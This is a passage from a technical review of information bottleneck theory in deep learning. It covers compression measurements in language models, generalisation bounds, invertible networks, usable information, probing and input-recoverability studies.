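Conklin and colleagues used 10,000 text samples of up to 512 tokens from C4, a large collection of web pages. Their main models were three sizes of OLMo2, whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout training. They also followed some SmolLM2 and Pythia models. In the table, B stands for a billion parameters, and the diagonal is the line where I(T;Y) equals I(X;T).

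| Model | What happened after the initial rise |
|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B and 32B | I(X;T) fell, and the models moved towards the diagonal |
| OLMo2 1B | Oscillated and slowly moved away from the diagonal |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Some compression, but no approach to the diagonal like that of the larger OLMo2 models |
| SmolLM2, two smaller sizes | Little compression, though the checkpoints start late in training |
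| Pythia 1.4B | Compressed |
| Pythia 6.9B | Still rising late in training |

In the OLMo2 7B model, compression began around the time the loss started to level off. With single tokens, I(X;T) fell while I(T;Y) stayed about the same. With three or four tokens, both fell, so the later phase removed measured information about the continuation too. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between what comes before and after a given point in a text, which makes it hard to compress one without the other. (They compare the single-token result with 2017 results on MNIST, but Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted information only for artificial tasks such as the 12-bit one.)

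The OLMo2 results suggest that small models have difficulty compressing, but the Pythia results suggest the opposite. Conklin and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of training. Both Pythia models saw about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for OLMo2 1B, so the larger Pythia model may not have finished its first phase. This is plausible, but the two families also differ in their training text and methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of data.

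The OLMo2 7B path kept its two phases when the researchers used 50 reference directions instead of 100, and when they used text from two other datasets. The pattern may still depend on using only directions and on averaging over layers.

### Is the diagonal the optimum?

Conklin and colleagues conclude that pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, brings large models close to optimal compression. They measure this with the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T), which is 1 on the diagonal. They could not compute the information curve for vocabularies much larger than 50,000 tokens, and they acknowledge that the curve generally lies below the diagonal.

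The difference matters for text because a context does not determine what comes next. Suppose X is a fair bit and Y agrees with it 90% of the time. An exact copy of X is an optimal representation, and it has 1 bit of information about X and 0.53 bits about Y, a ratio of 0.53. Adding noise to the copy raises the ratio, but never above 0.64. The ratio can therefore be well below 1 for an optimal representation, and it can rise just because a representation retains less information.

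The diagonal is not a strict limit here either. The data processing inequality puts every point on or below it only if T depends on X alone. In this study X is at most four tokens long, while T depends on everything the model has read up to that point, so T can contain information about the continuation that X lacks.

Rare sequences can also distort the ratio. If every context and every continuation occurred only once in the sample, the estimator would subtract the same average entropy for both, and the ratio would be 1 for any model, even an untrained one. Conklin and colleagues report that estimates with up to three tokens begin to stabilise within 5,000 samples, but those with four are noisy and sometimes cross the diagonal. They also find higher ratios with longer contexts and interpret this as a sign that models learn to represent tokens in context, but rare sequences would also raise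 the ratio.

The remaining finding is that, in some large models, the directions of the vectors carry more smoothed information about nearby tokens at first and then less. It is still unknown whether these models end up near the information bottleneck optimum.

### Benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues also compared measurements of 47 fully trained models from six families with the models' average scores on six benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. The table shows Spearman's rank correlations between these measurements and the average score, using single tokens for X and Y.

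| Quantity | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| I(X;T) | −0.38 |
| I(T;Y) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| I(T;Y)/I(X;T) | 0.52 |
| Information about human preference | 0.76 |

Models that kept less information about the current token tended to score higher, and the ratio predicted scores better than either coordinate. The strongest predictor was preference information, a quantity outside the information plane that measures how well the vectors distinguish responses that human raters preferred from ones they rejected. For the instruction-following benchmark alone, preference information had a correlation of 0.39 with scores, while the ratio had almost no correlation (0.07).

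Models from the same family share much of their training data and design, so the 47 models provide less evidence than 47 independent ones would. Better data and training methods could also change both the vectors and the scores. Conklin and colleagues suggest using the ratio to choose checkpoints or decide when to stop training, but leave testing this to future work.

### Following a model from layer to layer

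Other studies of transformers, the architecture behind most language models, compare layers instead of following one point through training. *Model Inversion in Split Learning for Personalized LLMs* (2025) used binned estimates and found that information about the input rose in some middle layers instead of falling steadily with depth. *The Generalization Ridge* (2025) reports that information about the target rises through the early layers of several models, peaks in the middle and declines towards the end.

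Such rises do not necessarily violate the data processing inequality. A transformer's attention copies information between positions, so the vector at one position can gain information previously stored at another. The vectors at all positions taken together cannot gain information, because each block computes its output from the previous block's output alone. Binned estimates can also rise for reasons that apply to any deterministic network.

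*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) measured "prompt entropy", which is high if the vectors for the tokens of one text spread evenly over many directions and low if one direction dominates. It is the same kind of matrix-based entropy as in the VGG-16 study, but computed from dot products between the vectors. The formula contains neither the input nor a label, so it measures geometry and does not give a coordinate in the information plane.

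In Pythia models, prompt entropy dropped in the middle layers and then rose again. This valley deepened during training and was more pronounced in larger models, across sizes from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. It was much weaker in BERT, which reads text in both directions, and in Mamba, which is not a transformer. Of five image models, only the one that predicts image patches in sequence had a valley. Skean and colleagues therefore attribute the valley to training on sequential prediction.

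Skean and colleagues also used each layer's vectors for 32 tasks, such as classifying and grouping texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, with average improvements between 2% and 16%. They describe the valley in prompt entropy as an information bottleneck that filters out noise. But the later rise in entropy cannot be a gain in information about the text, because a layer's vectors, taken together, cannot contain more of it than the previous layer's. Prompt entropy can therefore change substantially for reasons other than a change in information, and the earlier fall may only be a change in the vectors' geometry.

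Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the valley to the vector for the first token, which becomes extremely long in the middle layers. They proved that this must lower the entropy. For example, if 100 tokens have perpendicular vectors of length 1, the entropy is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. If only the first vector grows, to length 100, the entropy falls to 0.14 bits, although all 100 tokens are as easy to tell apart as before. In models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, the valley appeared at the same time as the long first vector. The long vector would not lower the soft entropy estimate in this way, because that estimator scales every vector to the same length.

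Researchers also disagree about whether the most useful representations are in the valley. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same drop in prompt entropy, but the vectors did poorly on its tests of how well they capture meaning at 40–60% of the model's depth, where entropy was low or had just begun to rise. The model clearly separated meaning from shared wording only in later layers, after entropy had started to rise.

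## Whether compression explains generalisation

The 2017 paper claimed that compression causes generalisation. People also make two weaker claims. One is that a small I(X;T) guarantees a small generalisation gap, the difference between test and training error. The other is that I(X;T) predicts which of several networks will have the smallest gap.

The three claims need different evidence. A guarantee needs a proof, and it is useful only if real networks meet its assumptions and the guaranteed gap is small enough to rule something out. Even a guarantee that holds for every network may not help predict their gaps, because all of them may be far below the limit. A prediction needs measurements on many trained networks, but not an explanation of why the two quantities correlate. A causal claim needs an experiment that changes I(X;T) without changing anything else that affects the gap, because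 I(X;T) may predict the gap well only because something else, such as weight decay, affects both.

### The input-compression bound

Tishby and Zaslavsky had argued for compression by replacing the number of values of T with 2^I(X;T) in an older error bound. Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby later turned the idea into a theorem about the generalisation gap. For N training examples and a probability of at least 1 − δ, the theorem gives

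gap² ≤ [2^I(X;T) + log(2/δ)] / 2N

A counting argument explains the bound's form. If T can take K values and there are two labels, there are 2^K possible rules for predicting the label from T. For any one rule chosen in advance, the error on N examples is probably close to the true error. A bound that holds for all 2^K rules at once needs an extra term proportional to K. The theorem replaces K with 2^I(X;T), the approximate number of typical values of T.

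The table applies the formula to 50,000 training examples, with δ = 0.05, the natural logarithm and a loss between 0 and 1.

| I(X;T) in bits | Largest possible gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 13 | 29 |
| 15.6 (log₂ N) | 71 |
| 16.6 (log₂ 2N) | 100 |

At 10 bits, the bound is useful. At log₂ N bits, it allows a two-class network with no training errors to be wrong on 71% of new inputs, which is worse than guessing. At log₂ 2N bits or more, it allows any error rate. Below that point, removing one bit halves the bound's main term, as doubling the training set would.

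Ordinary image classifiers exceed this limit because their I(X;T) is normally infinite or equal to the entropy of the images. The 50,000 training images alone account for 15.6 bits, and the distribution they come from almost certainly has far more entropy. Substituting a binned or kernel estimate does not help, because the theorem concerns the true value.

The theorem also assumes that the input has very many components, each depending directly on only a few others, and it holds only for typical inputs. Every combination of input and label must have a probability strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes tasks where each image has one correct class.

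Shwartz-Ziv and his co-authors add two caveats. When T carries little label information, exponentially many encoders (maps from X to T) share the same I(X;T), so the count of possible rules may be far too low. They say that SGD almost never reaches these encoders. The second, more serious caveat is that a network learns its encoder from the same examples that the bound uses to measure the training error. They acknowledge that this can cause considerable overfitting, but say that the diffusion phase of SGD avoids it. They do not prove this, and their argument relies on the disputed account of how SGD causes compression.

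The bound can fail badly without a fixed encoder. Suppose a two-class problem has 50,000 training images, and the encoder stores those in class B, outputting 1 for any stored image and 0 for any other. It makes no training errors, but it is right only half the time on new images. New images almost never match a stored one, so T is nearly constant and I(X;T) is close to 0. The formula would limit the gap between training and test error to 0.7 percentage points, but the real gap is 50.

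### Adding the cost of learning the encoder

In *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) proved a bound for learned encoders. They added a term, I(φ;S), for the information that the encoder φ carries about the training set S. The term is zero if training returns the same encoder for every dataset. It is very large in the memorising example, because the encoder contains a list of about 25,000 training images.

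Their measure of compression is the unnecessary information in a hidden layer, which is what the layer carries about the input beyond the label:

I(X;T|Y) = I(X;T) − I(T;Y)

In the three-bit example, a layer that keeps the first two bits has 2 − 1 = 1 unnecessary bit.

Kawaguchi and colleagues conclude that controlling the information bottleneck is one way to control generalisation error, but not a necessary one. Their theorem supports the guarantee, with the extra term, but also allows for networks that generalise without compressing.

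Whether the guarantee is useful depends on the size of the extra term. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, relate it to the length of a description of the network's weights θ:

I(φ;S) ≤ H(θ) ≤ average length of a code for θ

The weights determine the encoder, so the encoder cannot have more entropy than they do. But storing a million weights at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits, far too many to guarantee anything about generalisation from 50,000 examples. A useful guarantee requires a much shorter description of the trained weights.

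### Information in the weights

I(φ;S) resembles I(S;W), the mutual information between the training set S and the learned weights W. In a separate line of research, Xu and Raginsky (2017) used I(S;W) to bound the generalisation gap. I(S;W) measures how much the weights reveal about the training set, whereas I(X;T) measures how much a layer's activations reveal about the current input when the weights are fixed.

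The weights' information about the training set, I(S;W), can be large while a layer's information about its input is small, and vice versa. An untrained network with random weights has I(S;W) = 0, although its layers normally keep all the information about the input. Its predictions are equally poor on training and test data, so its expected generalisation gap is also zero. The memorising encoder is the reverse case, since one can recover thousands of training images from its weights but learn almost nothing about a new image from its output.

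Shwartz-Ziv cites a result by Achille and Soatto that information in the weights limits information in the activations. The untrained network is a counterexample if this is applied to I(S;W) and I(X;T) without further assumptions.

I(S;W) can also be infinite when training is deterministic. Yang and colleagues explain that later research avoids this by randomly choosing half of a pool of 2N examples for training, then measuring how much information the weights contain about which half was chosen. This quantity is finite because there are finitely many possible choices, but measuring it requires the unused half of the pool.

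### Measuring the length of a description

Yang and colleagues propose a measure that needs neither extra data nor an estimate of mutual information in high dimensions. It comes from the minimum description length principle, which compares models by the number of bits needed to describe the model and then the data using that model.

1. Divide the training set into about 40 blocks of increasing size. Charge log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits for each label in the first block if there are ten classes.
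2. Train the network on the first block and use it to predict the labels in the second. A label to which it gave a probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so 0.9 costs 0.15 bits and 0.1 costs 3.3 bits.
3. Continue training with the second block included, predict the third, and so on to the end.
4. Add up all the costs, then subtract what the same labels would cost if the final network predicted them. The remainder is the prequential regret.

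A receiver who has the images and the training procedure, but not the labels, can use the coded labels to repeat every training step and end up with the same network. The message therefore contains the labels and, indirectly, the network. Encoding the training labels with the final network takes few bits, so the regret looks like the number of bits needed to describe the network itself.

Yang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, measured by how likely the training procedure is to produce these weights from the given inputs. They assume that the final network gives the training labels at least as high a probability as one could infer from the weights and inputs. This assumption can fail if the network underfits or memorises very strongly, and they acknowledge that nobody can check it directly for a real network.

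They then derive a generalisation bound from the regret, but it is vacuous, because it permits a test error of 100% even when the regret is zero. The bound covers a random split of m + n examples into m for training and n for testing. If the network makes no training errors, the bound permits any set of test errors that a random split would place entirely in the test set with probability above a threshold. When all n test predictions are wrong, this probability is one divided by the number of possible splits. The threshold is this probability multiplied by δ/2 and by a factor of at most 1 that depends on the regret, so it is always lower. The bound is also vacuous when the network makes training errors, as is the version for randomised training.

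### Predicting the gap

Kawaguchi and colleagues found that generalisation error correlated with unnecessary information in many of their experiments. Yang and colleagues compared the published correlations for CIFAR-10 with those for the regret, which they measured on 540 networks trained with the same settings. The table gives Pearson and Spearman correlations with the gap in loss. Pearson's, unlike Spearman's, is high only if the points lie near a straight line.

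| Quantity | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;T), averaged over layers | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Information in all the weights about the training set | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight information plus I(X;T\|Y), for the layer with the lowest sum | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Here, networks with less measured information about the input tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. The average I(X;T) ranked the networks by gap as well as the measure with the added weight term, which mainly made the relationship more linear. But the I(X;T) values come from an adaptive kernel estimator like that of Chelombiev and colleagues, so they reflect how closely the activations cluster.

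The 540 networks are also less varied than they might seem. They are all residual networks and cover only 27 combinations of depth, weight decay strength and batch size, with three values of each. Each combination appears with four random seeds and five random subsets of 15,000 images. As in the earlier experiments with weight decay, the penalty could affect the generalisation gap and the activations separately.

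The pattern does not hold everywhere. In binary networks, the correlation between I(X;T) and accuracy was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and in language models a smoothed substitute for I(X;T) had only a modest negative correlation with benchmark scores.

The high correlation for the regret has a simpler explanation than compression. Each block is new to the network that predicts it, so the regret is the loss on held-out data, added up over training, minus the final training loss. The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss. On CIFAR-10, the network that predicts the last block has already trained on about 88% of the images. The regret is therefore close to a direct measurement of the gap, and we would expect a high correlation whether or not short descriptions cause good generalisation.

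Yang and colleagues found similarly strong correlations across 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Three of these networks had a negative regret, which cannot be an upper limit on a description length. All three had fitted fewer than 25% of their training images.

### Networks that discard nothing

If good generalisation required hidden layers to discard information, a network that cannot discard any would generalise poorly. One can build such a network by splitting each layer's activations into two halves, a and b, and passing on

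a and b + F(a)

where F can be any small network. The next layer receives a, so F(a) can be computed again and subtracted to recover b. Swapping the halves between layers lets both of them change.

Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) built i-RevNet, an image classifier with an invertible design. Shwartz-Ziv reports that it matched the best classifiers of its time, although its input can be reconstructed from every layer, whatever its weights. Only the final step, which turns the last representation into class scores, discards information.

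i-RevNet is a clearer counterexample than ordinary deterministic networks to the idea that hidden layers must compress. In theory, ordinary networks also keep nearly all the information in their input, but a defender of compression could object that much of it sits in decimal places too small to matter. That objection is much weaker for i-RevNet, because its design makes it practical to reconstruct the input from the hidden layers.

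Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reply that invertible networks may gradually separate relevant from irrelevant components, so that the final step can discard the irrelevant ones. This is plausible, but invertible layers cannot change I(X;T), so if the separation helps networks generalise, it cannot be seen on the horizontal axis of the information plane. Compression in the final step also doesn't distinguish networks that generalise well from those that don't, because a classifier with ten classes reduces its input to at most 3.3 bits even if it has only memorised its training set.

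A theory can give information loss a role in generalisation and still be compatible with i-RevNet. In *Conjugate Learning Theory*, Qi (2026) derives bounds on generalisation error that depend on the information lost through irreversible operations, the largest possible loss, and the uncertainty that relates features to labels. Under such a bound, a network that loses no information could still generalise well because of the other two factors.

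### Training with a bottleneck penalty

The most direct causal test is to add a penalty on I(X;T) to the training loss. Alemi and colleagues (2017) made this practical with the variational information bottleneck, which Shwartz-Ziv describes in his thesis. The network does not assign a single vector of activations to an input. It produces the parameters of a distribution p(t|x), usually a mean and a variance for each neuron, and draws T at random from it. A second network, q, predicts the label from T. The loss is

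average of −log₂ q(y|t) + λ · average of D(p(t|x) ‖ r(t))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, r is a chosen reference distribution such as a standard Gaussian, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is the usual cross-entropy.

The penalty is an upper bound on I(X;T) because it equals I(X;T) plus the divergence of T's overall distribution from r. For example, suppose there are two equally likely inputs, and a neuron's output T has a mean of −1 for one and 1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. If r is a standard Gaussian, the penalty is 1.18 bits, although T can carry at most 1 bit about which input was given. Training can therefore lower the penalty by moving T's overall distribution closer to r, without removing any information about X.

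If a network trained this way does better on new data, less information is only one possible reason. The noise itself can help. Take a linear predictor that multiplies an activation t by a weight a to predict a number y, and add noise z with mean 0 and variance σ² to the activation. The average squared error is then

average of (y − a(t + z))² = (y − at)² + a²σ²

The last term is weight decay on a, and it remains even when λ is zero. For smooth nonlinear predictors, small noise has a related effect. It penalises losses that curve sharply upwards around an activation, and so favours predictions that change little between nearby activations. The penalty also pulls the means towards those of r, which limits the size of the activations.

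Some of the work Shwartz-Ziv reviews points to the same overlap. Achille and Soatto connected a bottleneck penalty to training with multiplicative noise. Elad and colleagues found compression in ReLU networks trained on MNIST only when they used weight decay, and showed that binned information could be interpreted as a weight decay penalty.

A fair test would need control networks with the same noise but no information penalty, and others with a penalty only on the size of the activations. Even these controls would not show that the number of bits matters by itself, because two networks with the same I(X;T) and I(T;Y) can generalise differently. Suppose a layer outputs one of 1,000 codes, with similar images getting similar codes. Randomly permuting the codes leaves both quantities unchanged, but the next layer may now have to learn the label of each code separately, and would probably do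 worse on codes that were rare in training.

### Penalising information in a concept model

Concept bottleneck models first predict human-readable concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the class from those concepts. They often suffer from leakage, where the concept values also carry image information unrelated to their stated meaning. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalised I(X;C), the information that the concepts C carry about the image X, in these models. One version of the penalty used an estimate of I(X;C), and the other used the entropy of the concepts.

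The table gives class accuracy for a model that trains its concept and class predictors together, on three image datasets.

| Dataset | No penalty | Entropy penalty | Estimated I(X;C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (bird species) | 70.8% | 72.7% | 72.6% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.4% |
| aPY (objects) | 79.7% | 85.0% | 86.0% |

On CUB, both versions improved class accuracy in every type of model tested. One measure of leakage fell from 4.7 to 2.0 in the model shown here. On AwA2, accuracy hardly changed and sometimes fell.

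The penalty clearly had a useful effect, but the evidence that it worked by compression is weak. In some comparisons, the models without a penalty compressed the image more than the penalised ones. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that unpenalised models "over-compress" and lose features they need for the task. If so, some of the penalised models performed better while keeping more information about the image. Tests of six penalty strengths were also inconclusive and showed no steady relationship between more pressure to compress and better performance.

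The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of the penalty, because the penalised models needed a variational approximation as well. Higher accuracy on new images does not show that the gap between training and test error shrank, because accuracy can also improve when a model fits the task better.

### Replacing information with synergy

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, respond to the problems with I(X;T) by replacing it. Their theory uses synergy, the information about a target that inputs provide only in combination. For N input features, they define it as

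Syn = I(X;Y) − (1/N) Σ [I(X₋ᵢ;Y) + I(Xᵢ;Y)]

where Xᵢ is one feature and X₋ᵢ is all the others. If Y records whether two random bits differ, neither bit says anything about Y alone, but together they determine it, so the synergy is 1 bit. If Y simply copies the first bit, the synergy is 0.

Their generalised bottleneck maximises

I(Z;Y) − (1/β) · C, with C = (1/2N) Σ [I(X₋ᵢ;Q) + I(Xᵢ;Q)]

Z is the network's prediction. Q is a variable built from predictions and labels that gives more weight to pairs that occur together more often than chance. C is low when neither single features nor incomplete sets of features reveal much about Q. C replaces I(X;T) on the horizontal axis, so compression now means that C falls.

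Because the formula does not include the hidden representation T, each network has one path instead of one per layer, and the plot cannot show what happens inside the network.

Westphal and colleagues repeated Saxe and colleagues' comparison of activation functions, using tanh, ReLU, leaky ReLU, softplus and Swish. With binning, the usual information plane showed compression only for tanh, while C fell for all five functions. C also fell in small networks that learned arithmetic functions and in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The fall in C for ReLU does not contradict the earlier finding, which concerned a different quantity.

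The results still depend on the estimator. With kernel density estimates, C again fell for all five activation functions, but the ResNet plots had no interpretable pattern. A third method assumes a Gaussian relationship after rescaling each variable. With this method, both I(X;T) and C often fell in the comparison of activation functions, and C often rose again later, but the plots for ResNets and BERT were uninterpretable.

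Computation also limits the method, since each point requires 2N + 1 estimates of mutual information. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so Westphal and colleagues first reduced it to 50 components. They then used 5,000 images and 30 bins. With 49 components at a time, nearly every image probably has its own pattern of bins, so the estimate of I(X₋ᵢ;Q) is just the entropy of Q in the sample, whatever the features contain.

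The measure also depends on how many irrelevant features the input has. If Y depends on whether two particular bits differ, adding 48 random bits to the input reduces the synergy from 1 bit to 0.04 bits. For a perfect predictor of this label, C is then 0.48 bits, almost the same as the 0.5 bits for a label that copies a single bit.

To connect synergy with generalisation, Westphal and colleagues trained ResNets of eight depths on randomly cropped and flipped images. They then trained a second network to predict each ResNet's outputs from the unaltered images. The generalisation gap tended to be smaller when the second network could not predict a larger share of the output uncertainty (correlation −0.79). They interpret this share as synergy between the image and the alteration. But the share includes any dependence on the crop or flip, and the ResNets also differed in depth.

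Their theorem linking the new objective to the old one has a more basic problem as an explanation of generalisation. It assumes perfect training accuracy, so that Q, Z and Y are all equal. Under that assumption, C depends only on the training inputs and their labels, so a network that has learned the task has the same C as one that has memorised the training set, however much their errors on new data differ.

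## What the two numbers say about a trained model

Someone interpreting a trained model wants to know what each layer represents and how the rest of the network uses it. The information plane gives only two totals per layer, and even exact values would not answer most of these questions.

### Two layers at one point

In the earlier three-bit problem, now with each bit written as −1 or 1, the label is the first bit, a. One layer outputs the first two bits, a and b. A scrambled version of that layer outputs b and the product ab.

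| a | b | Label | Plain layer (a, b) | Scrambled layer (ab, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

Both layers sit at (2,1), because multiplying the scrambled layer's two outputs gives a again.

A linear classifier computes a score w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + c and predicts 1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. For the plain layer, setting w₁ = 1 and w₂ = c = 0 classifies every pattern correctly. For the scrambled layer, the scores for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) must both be positive. They add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The scores for (−1, 1) and (1, −1) must both be negative, and they also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. Since c can't be both, every linear classifier gets at least one of the four patterns wrong.

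Layers can also differ in ways other than the form of the code and still share the same point. The table gives pairs of such layers, all at (2,1).

| What the point leaves out | Two layers that share it |
|---|---|
| Which features the layer encodes | One stores the first and second bits, the other the first and third |
| Where it encodes them | Neuron 1 stores the label in one layer, neuron 2 in the other |
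| In what form | (a, b) in one, (ab, b) in the other |
| Whether later layers use them | The next layer gives b a large weight in one network and a weight of zero in the other |

The last row can also apply to the label, for example when a later layer is too narrow to pass on the label information, as Geiger notes.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that does distinguish the plain layer from the scrambled one. It depends on a class of predictors, V, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain size. In the notation used here, with the average taken over examples,

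H_V(Y) = lowest average of −log₂ f(y) for predictors f in V that receive no input

H_V(Y|T) = lowest average of −log₂ f(y|t) for predictors f in V that receive T

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

The last line is the usable information, the number of bits by which T improves the best prediction available in the class V. Xu and colleagues require that if a predictor in V can output certain label probabilities, V also contains one that outputs those probabilities for every input. The best prediction without T is then still available when T is given, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals I(T;Y).

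Let V be the set of linear classifiers with a sigmoid output. For the plain layer, increasing the weights brings the probability of the correct label arbitrarily close to 1, so the usable information is 1 bit. For the scrambled layer, neither output alone is related to the label, and any nonzero weight increases the loss on some patterns more than it reduces it on others. The best classifier in V therefore always gives both labels a probability of ½, and the usable information is 0 bits. If V also includes networks with a hidden layer, the usable information is 1 bit for both layers.

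Processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages as an example. A message and its encrypted version have the same mutual information with whatever the message is about, since unlimited computation could break the code. A reader who cannot break the code gets almost nothing from the encrypted version, so decrypting it increases the information that reader can use.

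A network layer can do the same for the scrambled code. Three neurons can record whether at least one of the two scrambled outputs is 1, whether both are, and whether b is 1. All four patterns stay distinct, so the new layer is also at (2,1). But the label is now 1 exactly when the first two neurons agree. A linear classifier can detect this by subtracting one from the other, so the usable information for linear classifiers rises from 0 to 1 bit.

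This does not contradict the data processing inequality. If g is the processing step, applying a predictor f to g(T) is the same as applying the combined predictor f∘g to T. With unlimited predictors, f∘g is always available, so processing cannot help. Processing can help when the class of predictors is restricted, because the class may contain f but not f∘g. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features in general, which create no new information and only make existing information easier to use.

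Mutual information can fail to distinguish things that plainly differ. In one set of videos that Xu and colleagues studied, digits move without any randomness. Every pair of frames in that set has the same mutual information, so it cannot reveal their order. The information usable by an image-prediction network still revealed the order of frames less than nine steps apart. Mutual information also usually fails to distinguish the layers of a deterministic network, because on a finite dataset they nearly always fall on the same point in the information plane.

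Usable information is also easier to estimate. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which is to train one model with the inputs and another with an empty input, then subtract the first model's loss from the second's. Xu and colleagues proved a limit on the estimation error when all the log probabilities are bounded. One part of the limit grows with the flexibility of the model class, and the other shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. For most classes in use, the first part also shrinks at this rate as examples are added.

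One can also calculate the difference for a single example, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that this value can be negative. If a model gives the correct label a probability of ½ without the input and ¼ with it, the difference is −1 bit.

A drawback of this measure is that its value depends on both the representation and the chosen class of predictors. Xu and colleagues studied representations trained to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one type of network. On three datasets, these representations mostly hid the attribute from that type, but other types could extract more of it. A value of zero for linear classifiers therefore does not guarantee that the information is gone.

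### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations while the network's own weights stay fixed. It can be trained to predict any property of the input, not just the label the network was trained on. If V is the type of probe, its average loss on new examples estimates H_V(Y|T), though training may not find the best probe of that type. Subtracting the loss from H(Y) also gives a lower bound on I(T;Y), because no predictor has a lower average loss than the true label probabilities given T.

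Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, began a dispute over how powerful a probe should be. Many researchers had preferred simple probes because a powerful one might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network had learned. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang had proposed control tasks, which give each word in the vocabulary a random label, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang recommended probes with high selectivity, meaning much better accuracy on the real task than on the control.

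Pimentel and colleagues disagreed. If the aim is to estimate I(T;Y), the probe with the lowest loss on new data gives the tightest lower bound, however complex it is. They saw no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding it. They also objected that a look-up table is the best solution to a control task, so selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a normal part of knowing a language.

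Their own argument then led them to doubt the whole enterprise. The language model BERT almost certainly gives different vectors to different sentences. In principle one could therefore recover a sentence from its vectors, and they contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would measure something about the language and nothing about BERT. (An untrained network would get the same score if it kept the sentences distinct.)

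Real probes are imperfect, and experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how much that matters. They trained probes to identify parts of speech in eleven languages, comparing BERT's vectors with those of fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the best. The table shows the estimates for three of the languages, in bits.

| Language | Entropy of the labels | Left after seeing BERT | Left after seeing fastText | BERT's advantage |
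|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

If these were true mutual information values, the last column could not be negative, because a BERT vector identifies both the word and its context. Yet BERT's estimate was higher in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to the difficulty of learning from a limited training set. On a second task, labelling the grammatical relation between two words, BERT's estimate was higher in every language, but by at most 12% of the label entropy.

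So the probes measured usable information. Pimentel and colleagues reach a similar view. They recommend that future work define how easily a probe can extract information, and say that attempts to do so are lacking, with the possible exception of the proposal by Xu and colleagues.

Later work has tried to make the choice of probe less arbitrary. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that Hewitt and Liang's control on the labels and Pimentel and colleagues' control on the representations are equivalent if the control is randomised. According to *Bird's Eye* (2021), Voita and Titov used the minimum description length principle to limit the size of the probe. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) examines whether a property is encoded in a few neurons or spread across many. It still ranks probes by their mutual information estimates, and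 acknowledges that this is poorly suited to a question about structure.

Pimentel and colleagues are right about mutual information, but mutual information is the wrong target for interpreting a model. It is more useful to choose predictors that resemble what the next layer can compute. Since a neuron starts from a weighted sum of its inputs, a linear probe is a reasonable choice. If the probe succeeds, the next layer could extract the property, but no probe of the activations can show whether it does. A probe can also succeed by relying on accidental regularities in its training data, a problem that *Bird's Eye* mentions.

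### Reconstructing a layer's input

A similar practical test for the horizontal axis is how well a decoder can reconstruct the input from a layer's activations. Geiger describes a study in which Darlow and Storkey estimated I(X;T) with an image generator and limited their claim to the information that the generator could use to recover the images.

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* applies the idea to one layer at a time. A convolutional layer applies its filters to a small patch of its input at each position. The researchers took a patch, computed the layer's output at that position, and trained a decoder to reconstruct the patch from the output. The target was the layer's own input and not the original image, so earlier layers could not directly cause a reconstruction to fail. The main decoder was linear, and its score was

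R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the patches)

on images that the decoder had not seen. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average patch.

The study covers nine classifiers trained on ImageNet and uses 40,000 images to train the decoder and 8,000 to test it. Among layers with filters larger than one pixel, the score fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last in seven networks, including VGG16 and ResNet50. It fell only to 0.66 in MobileNetV2, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose again at the end.

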